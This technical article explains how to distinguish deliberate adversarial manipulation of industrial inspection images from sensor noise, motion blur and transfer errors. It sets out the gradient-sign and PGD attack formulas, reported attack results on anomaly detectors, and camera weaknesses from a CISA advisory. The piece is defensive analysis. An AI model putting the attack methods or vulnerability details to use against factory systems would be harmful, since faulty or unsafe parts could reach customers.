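# Telling adversarial manipulation from sensor noise and transmission errors in industrial images

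## Inspection images, deliberate manipulation and ordinary faults

In automated visual inspection, a camera photographs each manufactured part, a trained model (the inspection model) decides from the photograph whether the part is good or defective, and a machine removes the rejected parts from the line.

The model usually has only the photograph to judge from, and many ordinary faults can degrade it. Sensors are noisy, cameras shake, motors leak electrical interference into cables, and data is lost on the way to the computer. Unintended loss of image quality like this is called benign degradation. A person can also alter an image on purpose so that the model gets the answer wrong. The two can look the same at the end of the line, since either can send a good part to the scrap bin or a cracked one to a customer. Their remedies have very little in common, because a loose connector needs a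 technician, while an intruder on the plant network needs a security team and perhaps a recall.

### From the part to the verdict

On a typical production line, a position sensor detects the part and triggers the camera. The shutter opens, and light builds up an electrical charge in each pixel of the image sensor. The camera converts each charge into a whole number, commonly from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and adds a little random noise. It sends the numbers over a cable or network to a computer, where the inspection model returns accept or reject. The image chain is the whole path from the light on the image sensor, through digitisation, transfer and storage, to the model.

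Real chains have more handovers than that. *Hardware-Assisted Security Enhancements for an FPGA-ARM Embedded Vision System in IoT Applications* (Sledevič and Andriukaitis, 2026) describes one built around an industrial camera with about two million pixels. The camera feeds a programmable chip, which formats each frame and stores it in memory. A small processor then reads the frame and streams it over a network to a desktop computer. The system ran at 100 frames a second, producing more than a gigabit of data every second. Without a built-in check, damage or tampering at any of these handovers reaches the inspection model only as a slightly different picture.

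The accept-or-reject rule also matters. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that inspects plastic strips of five liquid-filled vials on a pharmaceutical line. The machine grips each strip from the conveyor, carries it into a carousel and photographs it, with 500 milliseconds between acquisitions. The software takes three frames, finds the five vials in each and divides every vial into four regions. It scores the resulting 60 patches and rejects the product if even one is bad.

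Rejecting a strip because of a single high-scoring patch is sensible for medicines, but it means that a transfer error (unintended damage to image data between the camera and the inspection model) that ruins one patch could scrap a good strip. Getting a defective strip to pass is harder, because someone must lower the score of every patch in which the defect shows.

### Two kinds of inspection model

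A defect classifier learns from labelled examples of both good and defective parts. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) uses images of printed wooden popsicle sticks, where a pale logo counts as a defect. The dataset has 1,212 images, 700 of good sticks and 512 of bad ones.

Few factories have anything near that balance, since good parts vastly outnumber defective ones on most lines. Ferrari and colleagues give this as the reason why training a classifier is difficult there. The usual solution is an anomaly detector, which is trained only on images of good parts and scores each new image by how far it departs from them. Images that score above a threshold fail.

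Their own model is an anomaly detector that compresses each patch, reconstructs it from the compressed version and scores how much the result differs from the original. The theory is that a model trained only on good vials will reconstruct flaws badly. PatchCore, the standard reference in the field, instead stores numerical descriptions of patches from good parts and measures how far each new patch is from its nearest match.

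Anomaly detectors can confuse defects with image faults because they flag anything unlike the good parts. That includes a crack, but it may also include motion blur or a block of missing data. Defects are hard to distinguish from other differences even when the camera works perfectly. Ferrari and colleagues mention moving bubbles that simpler software confuses with foreign particles. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with marks that the manufacturing process leaves on a surface.

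### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image designed to make a model give a wrong answer. It is often too small for a person to notice. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. At ε = 8/255, no pixel's value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, or about 3% of the range.

To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient: a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest attack uses the gradient once. If S(x) is the anomaly score of image x, the altered image x′ is

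x′ = x + y · ε · sign(∇ₓS(x))

where y is +1 for a good part and −1 for a defective one. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction helps the attacker. On a good part the moves push the score up, and on a defective part they push it down. Against a defect classifier the same formula works with the model's error in place of S and without the y. Each pixel contributes next to nothing, but a patch of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 of them and they all push the same way, which random noise does not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the iterated form: it takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient before each one, and pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the limit.

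Three papers from 2025 report PGD attacks on anomaly detectors, using MVTec AD, a public dataset of industrial images in 15 categories, from carpet to screws. They give results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. Suppose two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good parts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The defective part scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a defective and a good part, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

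In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) proposed a hardened detector of the same name and used 1,000 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) proposed another hardened detector, COBRA, in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, and also used 1,000 steps, but at ε = 2/255. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) used 20 steps at ε = 8/255 to attack a detector that needs only a few defect-free images to start working.

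| Detector | ε | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 8/255 | 0.991 | 0.039 | Nafez and colleagues |
| SimpleNet | 8/255 | 0.996 | 0.023 | Nafez and colleagues |
| PatchGuard (hardened) | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 | Nafez and colleagues |
| PatchCore | 2/255 | 0.991 | 0.072 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
| ReContrast | 2/255 | 0.995 | 0.061 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
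| COBRA (hardened) | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
| Four-image detector | 8/255 | 0.975 | 0.258 | Khan and Krawczyk |
| The same, with their defence | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.762 | Khan and Krawczyk |

The AUROC fell far below 0.5 because the researchers altered both good and defective images, raising the scores of the good ones and lowering those of the defective ones until the ranking reversed. At an AUROC of 0.039, a defective part outscores a good one in about 1 of 25 comparisons. The smaller budget, under 1% of the brightness range, degraded PatchCore's performance nearly as much as the larger one.

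Hardening improves detection under attack but worsens it on clean images. PatchGuard and COBRA both train on attacked images, including artificial defects made from pictures of good parts, and on clean images both score on average about 0.1 below ordinary PatchCore. A factory would have this weaker detection every day, even if it was never attacked. Training on attacked images is not enough without the other changes PatchGuard and COBRA make. When Nafez and colleagues tried it on PatchCore, AUROC under attack reached only 0.143. Scores also vary widely between categories, with COBRA scoring 0.995 under attack on grid and 0.364 on screws.

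Khan and Krawczyk's defence barely lowers performance on clean MVTec AD images. Against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to account for it, the score drops from 0.762 to 0.671.

These figures are all close to a worst case, because the attackers had full access to the model, including its gradients, and changed the image files directly rather than through a camera. When Mirzaei and colleagues tried a black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's internals, COBRA still scored 0.834. A saboteur who only wanted bad parts to pass would also leave images of good parts unchanged, so the ranking would degrade less.

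### Where an attacker could get in

The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) separates physical attacks, which change the object or interfere with the camera's imaging process, from digital attacks on the image itself. Both are possible on a factory line, but they require very different access.

Anyone on the shop floor or at a supplier with access to the part or its surroundings can apply a sticker or printed pattern without a password, but the pattern has to keep working as light, angle and distance change. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on the blog of the industry group ISAGCA, mentions field tests in which environmental factors cut the success of such patches by up to 64%. On an inspection line, an anomaly detector trained on good parts may well flag the sticker as a defect. Someone within reach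 of the camera can also tamper with the lens or the lighting, which is a crude method but needs no login.

To tamper with the link between camera and computer, an attacker needs access to the cable or to the same stretch of network. The attacker can then change frames in transit, inject false data, or replay old frames. Sledevič and Andriukaitis describe replay as a way to hide an abnormal event or falsify an inspection result. To get into the computer, which may sit inside the camera housing, an attacker normally needs an account or a software flaw, and can then reach the stored images, the settings and possibly the model. The attacks in the table assume exact control over every pixel, which is realistic only on the link or the computer.

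Attackers could gain such access through documented weaknesses in smart cameras from the US company Cognex. Nozomi Networks, an industrial security firm, found nine weaknesses in one model, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory in September 2025. CISA's *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025) covers the In-Sight 2000, 7000, 8000 and 9000 series and the desktop software that configures them, in versions 5.x to 6.5.1. An attacker on the same local network, with no login, can extract a fixed password from publicly available software and use it to decrypt the camera's traffic. The same attacker can also capture user credentials during a firmware upgrade. On the Windows computer that runs the desktop software, any logged-in user can change the contents of a data folder.

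According to Nozomi Networks, the folder holds camera backups containing the jobs that the camera runs, so an administrator who restores a doctored backup loads the attacker's job. A user with a restricted camera account can also create a new administrator account. NIST's *CVE-2025-53969 Detail* (2025) classifies this flaw as client-side enforcement of server-side security, meaning that the desktop program, not the camera, checks the user's rights. Nozomi Networks reports that no patches are planned; Cognex describes the products as legacy systems and advises customers to move to newer ones. At the time of the advisory, CISA had received no reports of public exploitation.

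The advisory warns of stolen credentials, modified files and disabled cameras. These weaknesses also make image manipulation possible, though the advisory does not describe any. An intruder with full control of a smart camera could rewrite the inspection job and would not need a subtle perturbation. A perturbation makes more sense for someone who can write to the image stream but not to the settings, or who wants the archived images to look normal afterwards.

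A search found no confirmed adversarial-image attack on a working production line. The ISAGCA post, which warns manufacturers about this threat, cites studies and a survey of security leaders but no incident. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and it doesn't show that none has happened. A victim might not know about an attack, because the result of a successful perturbation looks like an ordinary inspection mistake.

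### Three explanations and a two-way test

When an inspection model gives a suspicious verdict, the image may be clean, degraded by accident or deliberately manipulated. If the image is clean, either the part is odd or the model has made a mistake. Sledevič and Andriukaitis similarly divide integrity failures in image data into accidental ones, caused by noise or electromagnetic interference, and malicious ones. Accidental degradation and manipulation can also occur together, as when a shaking camera photographs a part that someone has tampered with.

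A manipulation detector is a separate test for whether someone has deliberately altered an image. If its designer tunes it only on clean and attacked images, it has to label a noisy frame as one or the other, even if the frame resembles neither. If its score measures distance from clean images, it may well label the frame an attack. Raising the threshold until noisy frames pass also lets weak attacks through. Where the scores of degraded and manipulated images overlap, no single threshold classifies both correctly. A third label, "degraded", would let the line retake the image or call maintenance.

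The following counts are invented, but they show how the usual error measures treat the problem. A two-way detector examines 1,000 images:

| True state of the image | Flagged as an attack | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Degraded | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Manipulated | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The detection rate is the share of manipulated images that the detector flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unmanipulated images that it flags, here 39 of 950, or 4.1%. Both rates depend on the threshold, unlike AUROC, which is the chance that a random manipulated image scores above a random unmanipulated one. None of the three measures gives the chance that a particular flag is a real attack, because that also depends on the prior probability of attack, meaning how likely manipulation was before any test.

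The false-alarm rate is 1% for clean images and 60% for degraded ones, a large difference that the overall rate hides. If the designer had tested only on clean and manipulated images, the middle row would be missing, and the published result would be 90% detection with 1% false alarms. If a worn bearing on a production line blurred every image for a whole shift, the same detector could flag more than half of them.

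## Sensor noise and why a random error rarely acts like an attack

Two images of the same part, taken with a fixed camera under steady light, will differ slightly in most of their pixel values. These differences are sensor noise. It is the mildest form of benign degradation, but it occurs in every frame, so a manipulation detector must tolerate it to be useful.

### Where the noise comes from

Most of the noise in a well-lit image comes from the random arrival of photons. A pixel that collects 5,000 electrons on average collects somewhat more or fewer in each exposure. The count follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation, or typical error, is the square root of the mean, about 71 electrons here. Better electronics cannot remove this noise, which is called photon noise or shot noise.

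The camera also adds read noise and quantisation noise. Read noise arises in the circuits that turn the charge into a voltage and amplify it, and it doesn't depend on brightness. Quantisation noise comes from rounding the result to a whole number. The rounding error can lie anywhere within half a step either way, which gives a variance of 1/12 of the squared step size.

Camera makers measure all this with EMVA 1288, a standard from the European Machine Vision Association. In Release 4.0, EMVA (2021) adds the three variances together:

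σ² = K²σ_d² + 1/12 + K(μ − μ_dark)

Here σ² is the noise variance of a pixel and μ is its average value, with pixel values measured in brightness steps. μ_dark is the average value with no light, σ_d is the noise in darkness, in electrons, and K is the gain, in brightness steps per electron. The first two terms are constant and the third is proportional to the signal, so a plot of variance against brightness is a straight line with slope K. The slope is K because, by the Poisson rule, an average of N electrons from light has variance N. The gain multiplies the signal by K and the variance by K², so the variance K²N is K times the signal KN.

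To find the line for a particular camera, an engineer takes two images of an evenly lit surface at the same exposure, subtracts one from the other and halves the variance of the difference. Repeating this at many exposures gives the camera's calibration curve. With a million pixels, the standard error of each variance estimate is about 0.14%.

### How noise compares with an attack budget

A sensor that holds 10,000 electrons at full scale and has an 8-bit output has a K of 0.0255 steps per electron. At half exposure it collects 5,000 electrons, and the shot noise is 71 electrons, or 1.8 steps out of 255. Adding rounding and a read noise of 10 electrons, an assumed but ordinary figure, raises the total only from 1.80 to 1.84 steps.

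Mirzaei and colleagues defeated PatchCore with a perturbation budget of 2/255, which limits the attack to changing each pixel by at most two intensity levels. This camera's everyday noise is about the same size and exceeds two levels in more than a quarter of the pixels, so amplitude alone cannot distinguish the attack from noise.

Fast production lines make the noise worse because they need short exposures to freeze the motion of the part. A short exposure collects less light, and operators often raise the gain to compensate. If the example camera exposes for a quarter of the time at four times the gain, the image looks equally bright, but each pixel collects only 1,250 electrons. Shot noise falls to 35 electrons, but each electron now counts for four times as many steps, so the noise doubles to 3.6 steps. In *Technical Problem*, the camera maker Basler recommends exposing for longer or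 adding light.

Heat frees electrons in the sensor even in darkness. They build up at a rate called the dark current, and because their number also follows a Poisson distribution, they add noise as well as brightness. Short exposures reduce both by leaving less time for electrons to build up. An older Dalsa camera manual gives the rule of thumb that dark current doubles every 7–8 °C, which would mean a roughly sixteenfold rise in a cabinet that warms by 30 °C. EMVA dropped its doubling formula in Release 4.0 because many modern sensors no longer follow one, so a factory has to measure its own cameras at their working temperature.

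### Errors that stay in place

Some sensor errors do not vary from frame to frame. Each pixel has a slightly different dark level and sensitivity to light, and whole rows or columns can be offset from their neighbours. These fixed differences are strictly nonuniformity, not noise. The calibration procedure uses a pair of images because subtracting one from the other cancels them. Other row patterns do change between frames, and *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) includes this banding as a separate term in its noise model.

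A hot pixel has far more dark current than its neighbours, 10 to 20 times the normal rate in some of Dalsa's examples. It shows up as a bright dot even in a dark image. According to Allied Vision's *Alvium Cameras DPC AppNote*, a hot pixel's value rises with exposure time and temperature, whereas a "stuck" pixel stays near white or black regardless of the light.

Hot pixels also accumulate. Teledyne, another camera maker, attributes them to natural cosmic radiation in *How We Test for Defective Pixels* and reports that the damage generally occurs after manufacture, particularly in shipping and handling. *Image degradation from hot pixel defects* (2019) relates the number of new defects per square millimetre per year to roughly the inverse cube of pixel size, multiplied by the square root of the gain setting. Halving the pixel size would produce about eight times as many. Cameras usually leave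 the factory with a stored list of pixels to correct, but IDS points out in *Adaptive hot pixel correction* that the list reflects conditions at the time of testing. A camera that runs hotter or longer than it did during testing can show hot pixels that aren't on the list.

### Why direction matters more than size

Suppose an inspection model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d for an image with d pixels. The gradient of this score is simply the list of weights, so the one-step gradient attack moves each pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight. The total shift is

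ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Random noise pushes some pixels the right way and others the wrong way, and most of the pushes cancel. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variances add, and the score shifts by a random amount with standard deviation

σ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The square root is the Euclidean length of w. With 10,000 pixels, weights of +1 or −1, and ε and σ both equal to two steps, the attack shifts the score by 20,000, while the noise typically shifts it by 200.

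Real weights vary in size. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, their average magnitude is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, and for equal ε and σ the aligned shift is about 0.8√d times as large as the typical random shift. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 50,176 and √d is 224, so the aligned shift is about 180 times as large.

A part's distance from the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the verdict changes, is the gap between its score and the reject threshold divided by the length of w. The example camera's noise typically moves an image about 1.8 steps towards or away from that boundary. It would move an image at least nine steps in the wrong direction about once in 3.5 million frames. An attack with a budget of two steps per pixel moves the image about 357 steps. For this linear model, the attack can therefore change the verdict on any part between nine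 and 357 steps from the boundary, while noise almost never would.

An attack gets stronger as the number of pixels grows, while the noise still moves the image 1.8 steps towards the boundary. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) contains a related result for regression models. Under its stated conditions, nobody can guarantee robustness to per-pixel changes larger than the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so quadrupling the pixel count halves that limit.

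The ratio of 180 assumes that the whole image matters. If only 100 pixels carry any weight, as might happen when a model checks one small weld, the ratio drops to about eight. It also assumes that errors are independent. If all the weights are equal and the noise shifts each row of 224 pixels together, the score moves about 15 times as much as it would under independent noise of the same amplitude, because errors within a row no longer cancel each other.

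### What carries over to deep networks

Applying this argument to a deep network, which is not a weighted sum, requires evidence that the network's decision boundary is nearly flat at the scale of these changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary curves little enough, random noise must have about √d times the Euclidean length, measured over all pixels, of the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the answer. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the factor is about 400.

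Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can change the image only in a random selection of directions. With m directions out of d, the smallest successful change should be √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. They tested this on four networks, with 1,000 images for each, and the average result stayed within 10% of the prediction even when the attacker could use only 1% of the directions, which requires a change about ten times as long. A disturbance can therefore be mostly random and still dangerous if someone chose the rest of it. They supported the flatness assumption with two-dimensional slices through the boundary, because measuring its curvature directly was too difficult.

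Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked in the other direction, from errors in noise to the existence of attacks. For a linear model,

distance to the boundary = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

where −Φ⁻¹ converts an error rate into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a model that makes 1% errors under noise of σ = 0.1 must therefore have an error only 0.23 away from the clean image. The noisy images themselves lie much further out. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs with 3,072 values each, they are typically 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

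When they compared real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with this formula, most test images fell close to the linear prediction. They concluded that attacks and errors on noisy images are two forms of the same phenomenon, and that it is unsurprising to find adversarial perturbations so close to clean images. One exception was a hardened network for handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks better but handled noise no better.

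Their conclusion is compatible with noise being mostly harmless on a factory line. A σ of 0.1 is more than 25 steps out of 255, while the example camera has 1.8 steps of noise. At the camera's noise level, a boundary 0.23 away would be more than 30 standard deviations off, but an attacker could still reach it easily.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) later measured the gap between random noise and attacks directly in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They searched for a small successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on every image they could attack. They counted an image as flipped if at least one of these perturbations changed the classifier's answer. The table gives their results on test images, with the size of the noise relative to the smallest attack found. Figures for the first three datasets are medians over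 a series of two-class problems.

| Dataset and network | Values per image | Images open to attack | Flipped by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
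| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The ImageNet rows are the most relevant to inspection cameras because their images are closest in size. Nearly all of these images could be attacked, but noise up to ten times larger than the attack hardly ever had the same effect. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if just one of 2,000 tries succeeded, so the chance that any single noisy frame has that effect is probably well below 2.5%.

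Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary. If the nearest error is at distance ε and the noise is uniform within a ball of radius δ, the chance of an error is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as large as the attack, that is about one in ten million per try, too low to explain why 40.6% of images flipped. Real boundaries curve, and a gradient search doesn't always find the shortest attack, so the bound understates the risk from noise. It also needs care when applied to sensors, because it holds the total length of the noise fixed, whereas noise of a fixed size per pixel gets longer in total as the number of pixels increases.

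*NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial perturbations of ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. Both disturbed the network's internal activity, but the Gaussian noise did not easily change its classification. A manipulation detector that looks for such disturbances could therefore flag harmless noise.

Ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples also seem to fall on different images. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial task with a known boundary between the classes. The network's ordinary mistakes clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. The two kinds of error may therefore not be entirely the same phenomenon. On a production line, this suggests that a wrong verdict on an obviously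 good or obviously cracked part deserves more suspicion than one on a borderline part, although nobody appears to have tested this on industrial images.

The papers disagree about whether training on noisy images protects against attacks, so relying on it for protection would be unwise. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit, and Kindermans and Staats found a large one on their artificial task. Sutton and colleagues found little benefit on CIFAR-10 and a large drop in accuracy.

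### When noise does change verdicts

Random noise can easily change the result for a part whose score is already close to the threshold. A rule that rejects a product for its single worst patch, like the one on the vial line, also makes errors from noise more likely, because noise in any patch can cause a rejection.

The linear argument doesn't cover anomaly detectors that score an image by its distance from good parts, because noise in any direction increases that distance. If the score is the average squared difference between the image and a clean reconstruction, noise adds σ² to it in every frame. In the example camera, cutting the exposure to a quarter and raising the gain fourfold increases σ² from 3.4 to about 14. This adds about 10 to the score, more than the 9 added by a defect that darkens 1% of the pixels by 30 steps. Good parts would start to fail, even without an attacker or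 an unlucky alignment of the noise, until someone reset the threshold.

How much this matters depends on the detector. In *X-ray Anomaly Detection in Industrial Pipelines*, Papadam, Papaioannidis and colleagues trained several detectors on 300 X-ray images of insulated steel pipes without corrosion. They added Poisson noise to the training images but not to the 4,000 test images. At the lowest noise level, U-Flow's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.780, while PatchCore's fell only from 0.983 to 0.982. Even at the highest level, PatchCore scored 0.928. Factories usually have the opposite problem, where the training images are clean and the noise comes later, but the results show that a noise mismatch can badly damage one detector's performance and have little effect on another's on the same parts.

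Structured errors are even more dangerous. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network was 57% accurate on heavily noised photographs. Saving the same images as JPEG files reduced its accuracy to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. Nobody had designed the compression errors to fool the network. It is safe to assume that independent sensor noise will rarely act like an attack, but this assumption should not be applied to every accidental error in the image chain.

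### What the calibration curve can and cannot prove

Comparing an image's noise with the camera's calibration curve can reveal a crude attack, but a match doesn't prove that nobody has altered the image. Changing every pixel by two steps adds 4 to the example camera's variance of 3.4, more than doubling it, and that increase should be visible on a smooth, evenly lit part.

An attack that changes fewer pixels would be hard to detect from the variance on a running line. Suppose the attacker changes only the tenth of the pixels with the largest weights, by one step each. The variance rises by 0.1, or 3%, but in the linear model with Gaussian weights, the score still moves by about 25 times the typical effect of the noise. A laboratory could detect a 3% rise from two images of a plain surface. On a running line, however, each frame shows a different part, the part's texture mixes with the noise,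 and the sensor warms up during the work shift. An adaptive attacker could also smooth the frame slightly before adding the perturbation, so that the total variance returns to the expected curve.

Repeating an attack can help to hide it. In the simplified model that Sutton and colleagues analysed, a perturbation that works on one image is likely to work on others of the same class, so an attacker could add the same pattern to every frame. Subtracting two frames to measure the noise would then cancel the pattern along with the sensor's nonuniformity, and the measured noise would look normal.

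Noise that fits the curve is therefore only weak evidence that an image has not been manipulated. Noise that doesn't fit is no better as evidence of manipulation, because a hot sensor, a changed gain setting or new hot pixels can each cause a mismatch. So can ordinary processing inside the camera. EMVA warns that its linear model fails on images that software has denoised, sharpened or converted from raw sensor data to full colour, and *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* notes that the simple model is no longer adequate for a growing number of cameras.

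A technician can check some of these explanations in minutes by covering the lens and taking a few dark frames at the normal exposure and temperature. These frames will show any hot pixels, which stay at the same coordinates. Dots that move from frame to frame suggest impulsive noise on the link. However, dark frames pass through the same cable and computer as other images, so an intruder who controls either could alter them too.

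## Blur from vibration and motion

Motion blur occurs when a part moves relative to the camera during the exposure. Dark frames cannot reveal it because they record no light from the part. Each pixel in a blurred image collects light from several points on the part and records their average. *Image as an IMU* (2025) treats a blurred photograph as the average of a series of sharp "virtual images", each from a slightly different camera position. Independent sensor noise is mostly harmless because its errors cancel out, but blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so its errors do not.

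### How far a point travels

For steady motion, the length of the smear in pixels is

vt / p

where v is the speed of the part, t is the exposure time and p is the width of one pixel on the part. A belt moving at 0.5 m/s travels 100 micrometres during a 200-microsecond exposure. If each pixel covers 50 micrometres, the smear is two pixels long.

A common rule is to keep the smear below one pixel. According to Vision Doctor, a machine-vision reference site, the eye usually misses a smear of 0.5 to 2 pixels, but even this much makes measurements less accurate. Limiting smear requires short exposures, which need a lot of light. Opto Engineering's *Line speed, strobing and exposure time* gives the example of a part moving at 0.3 m/s, with each pixel covering about 8 micrometres of it. Keeping the smear to three pixels limits the exposure to 83 microseconds. The lens maker recommends flashing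 the lamp for that long, because continuous LED light is rarely bright enough.

Vibration moves a point back and forth, fastest at the centre of its path and slowest at the ends. The worst exposure is therefore centred on the midpoint. If the amplitude A is the distance from the midpoint to either end, and f is the frequency, the point travels from −A·sin(πft) to +A·sin(πft), a total of

2A·sin(πft)

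for exposures of up to half a cycle. A longer exposure can take in the whole path, 2A. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Influence of the Dynamic Characteristics of an Optical Bench*, also give the best case, A(1 − cos(πft)), for an exposure centred on a turning point.

With a 50 Hz vibration of 0.1 mm and the same 50-micrometre pixels, the largest smear is about 0.1 pixel for a 200-microsecond exposure and 1.2 pixels for a 2-millisecond exposure. The smallest smear at 2 milliseconds is 0.1 pixel, so one photograph may be sharp and the next visibly soft although nothing about the machine has changed. Taking several shots often yields a sharp one, which *Image Resolution Limits Resulting from Mechanical Vibrations* calls a "lucky shot". This doesn't work for a steadily moving belt, because its motion smears every shot equally.

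During fast vibration, with one or more full cycles in each exposure, a point in the image spends most of its time near the two ends of its path (Boreman, 2001, *Modulation Transfer Function in Optical and Electro-Optical Systems*). An edge can then appear double. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) contrasts this effect with the even softness of Gaussian blur. On a shiny part, the second edge might look like a crack.

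### Row-by-row readout and loss of focus

Many industrial cameras have a global shutter, which exposes all pixels at once. Rolling-shutter sensors expose each row for the same length of time but start each one slightly later than the one before. If a sensor has 2,000 rows that start 10 microseconds apart, the last row starts 20 milliseconds after the first. The example belt moves 0.1 pixel between one row and the next, so an upright edge leans by 200 pixels from top to bottom.

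The 50 Hz vibration completes one cycle in that time. If it runs along the rows, it bends a straight edge into a wave that reaches two pixels to each side. A 200-microsecond exposure limits the vibration's smear within each row to about 0.1 pixel, so the image can be sharp but distorted, which matters most for models that check dimensions. The wave is also useful evidence because its spacing gives the vibration's frequency. *Vibration Detection and Degraded Image Restoration of Space Camera* uses the staggered rows of a satellite camera to detect vibration in this way.

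Movement towards or away from the lens puts the part out of focus and spreads each point into a disc. In vibration tests of a long-range camera, Wang and colleagues found that the detector moved about 40 micrometres along the optical axis relative to the bench that holds it. At that camera's aperture, a focus error of this size makes a disc nearly two pixels wide. Defocus blur has no direction, so it lacks the most recognisable sign of motion.

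A wider lens aperture lets in more light for short exposures but reduces the range of distances in focus, so small changes in a part's height are more likely to blur it.

### How blur changes the verdict

Blur removes fine detail first. Wang and colleagues derive the loss for a pattern of regular stripes: steady motion multiplies the contrast by

sin(πb/L) / (πb/L)

where b is the length of the smear and L is the distance from one stripe to the next. A two-pixel smear leaves 90% of the contrast in stripes eight pixels apart, 64% at four pixels and none at two. Longer smears can create false detail, because the result can be negative. With a six-pixel smear and stripes four pixels apart, about a fifth of the contrast remains, but light and dark have swapped places.

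A scratch can fade in the same way. Suppose a scratch one pixel wide is 40 brightness steps darker than the surface, and the part's left and right edges differ from the background by 100 steps. A two-pixel smear across the scratch and edges turns the scratch into three pixels that are 10, 20 and 10 steps too dark, and changes the pixels on either side of each edge by 25 steps. If an anomaly detector adds up the squared differences from a sharp reference, the scratch adds 1,600 to the score of each row before the blur and only 600 after it. The blurred edges add 2,500 to each row, even on a good part.

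A threshold set to catch the scratch in sharp images would therefore falsely reject the blurred good part. Raising the threshold above 2,500 would let that part through, but it would also let through a scratched part in a sharp image. An attacker would want to cause these two mistakes, and here a loose bracket could cause both. The direction of motion also matters, because a scratch parallel to it loses contrast only at its ends.

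The pattern of changes distinguishes this blur from a standard adversarial perturbation. The blur changes pixels near edges by 25 steps, well over the 8 steps allowed by a budget of 8/255, and leaves smooth areas unchanged. A perturbation that moves every pixel by the full budget also changes the smooth areas.

### Measured effects on inspection models

Papadam and colleagues also tested motion blur on X-ray images of insulated pipes, because their scanner moves along the pipe as it records. They applied horizontal blur of 15, 30 and 45 pixels to the training images and left the test images clean, as they had with Poisson noise. The table gives AUROC for separating corroded pipes from sound ones. The last column shows results for medium blur combined with medium Poisson noise.

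| Detector | No blur | Low | Medium | High | Medium blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| STFPM | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.890 | 0.745 |
| PaDiM | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| DFKDE | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.789 | 0.697 | 0.804 |
| U-Flow | 0.991 | 0.842 | 0.764 | 0.657 | 0.695 |
| DFM | 0.952 | 0.650 | 0.497 | 0.468 | 0.542 |
| FastFlow | 0.969 | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.372 | 0.428 |

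At the lowest level of blur, FastFlow fell from near-perfect separation to worse than guessing, while PatchCore barely changed. Blur can therefore reverse the ranking, as the PGD attacks did, so a reversed ranking does not prove an attack.

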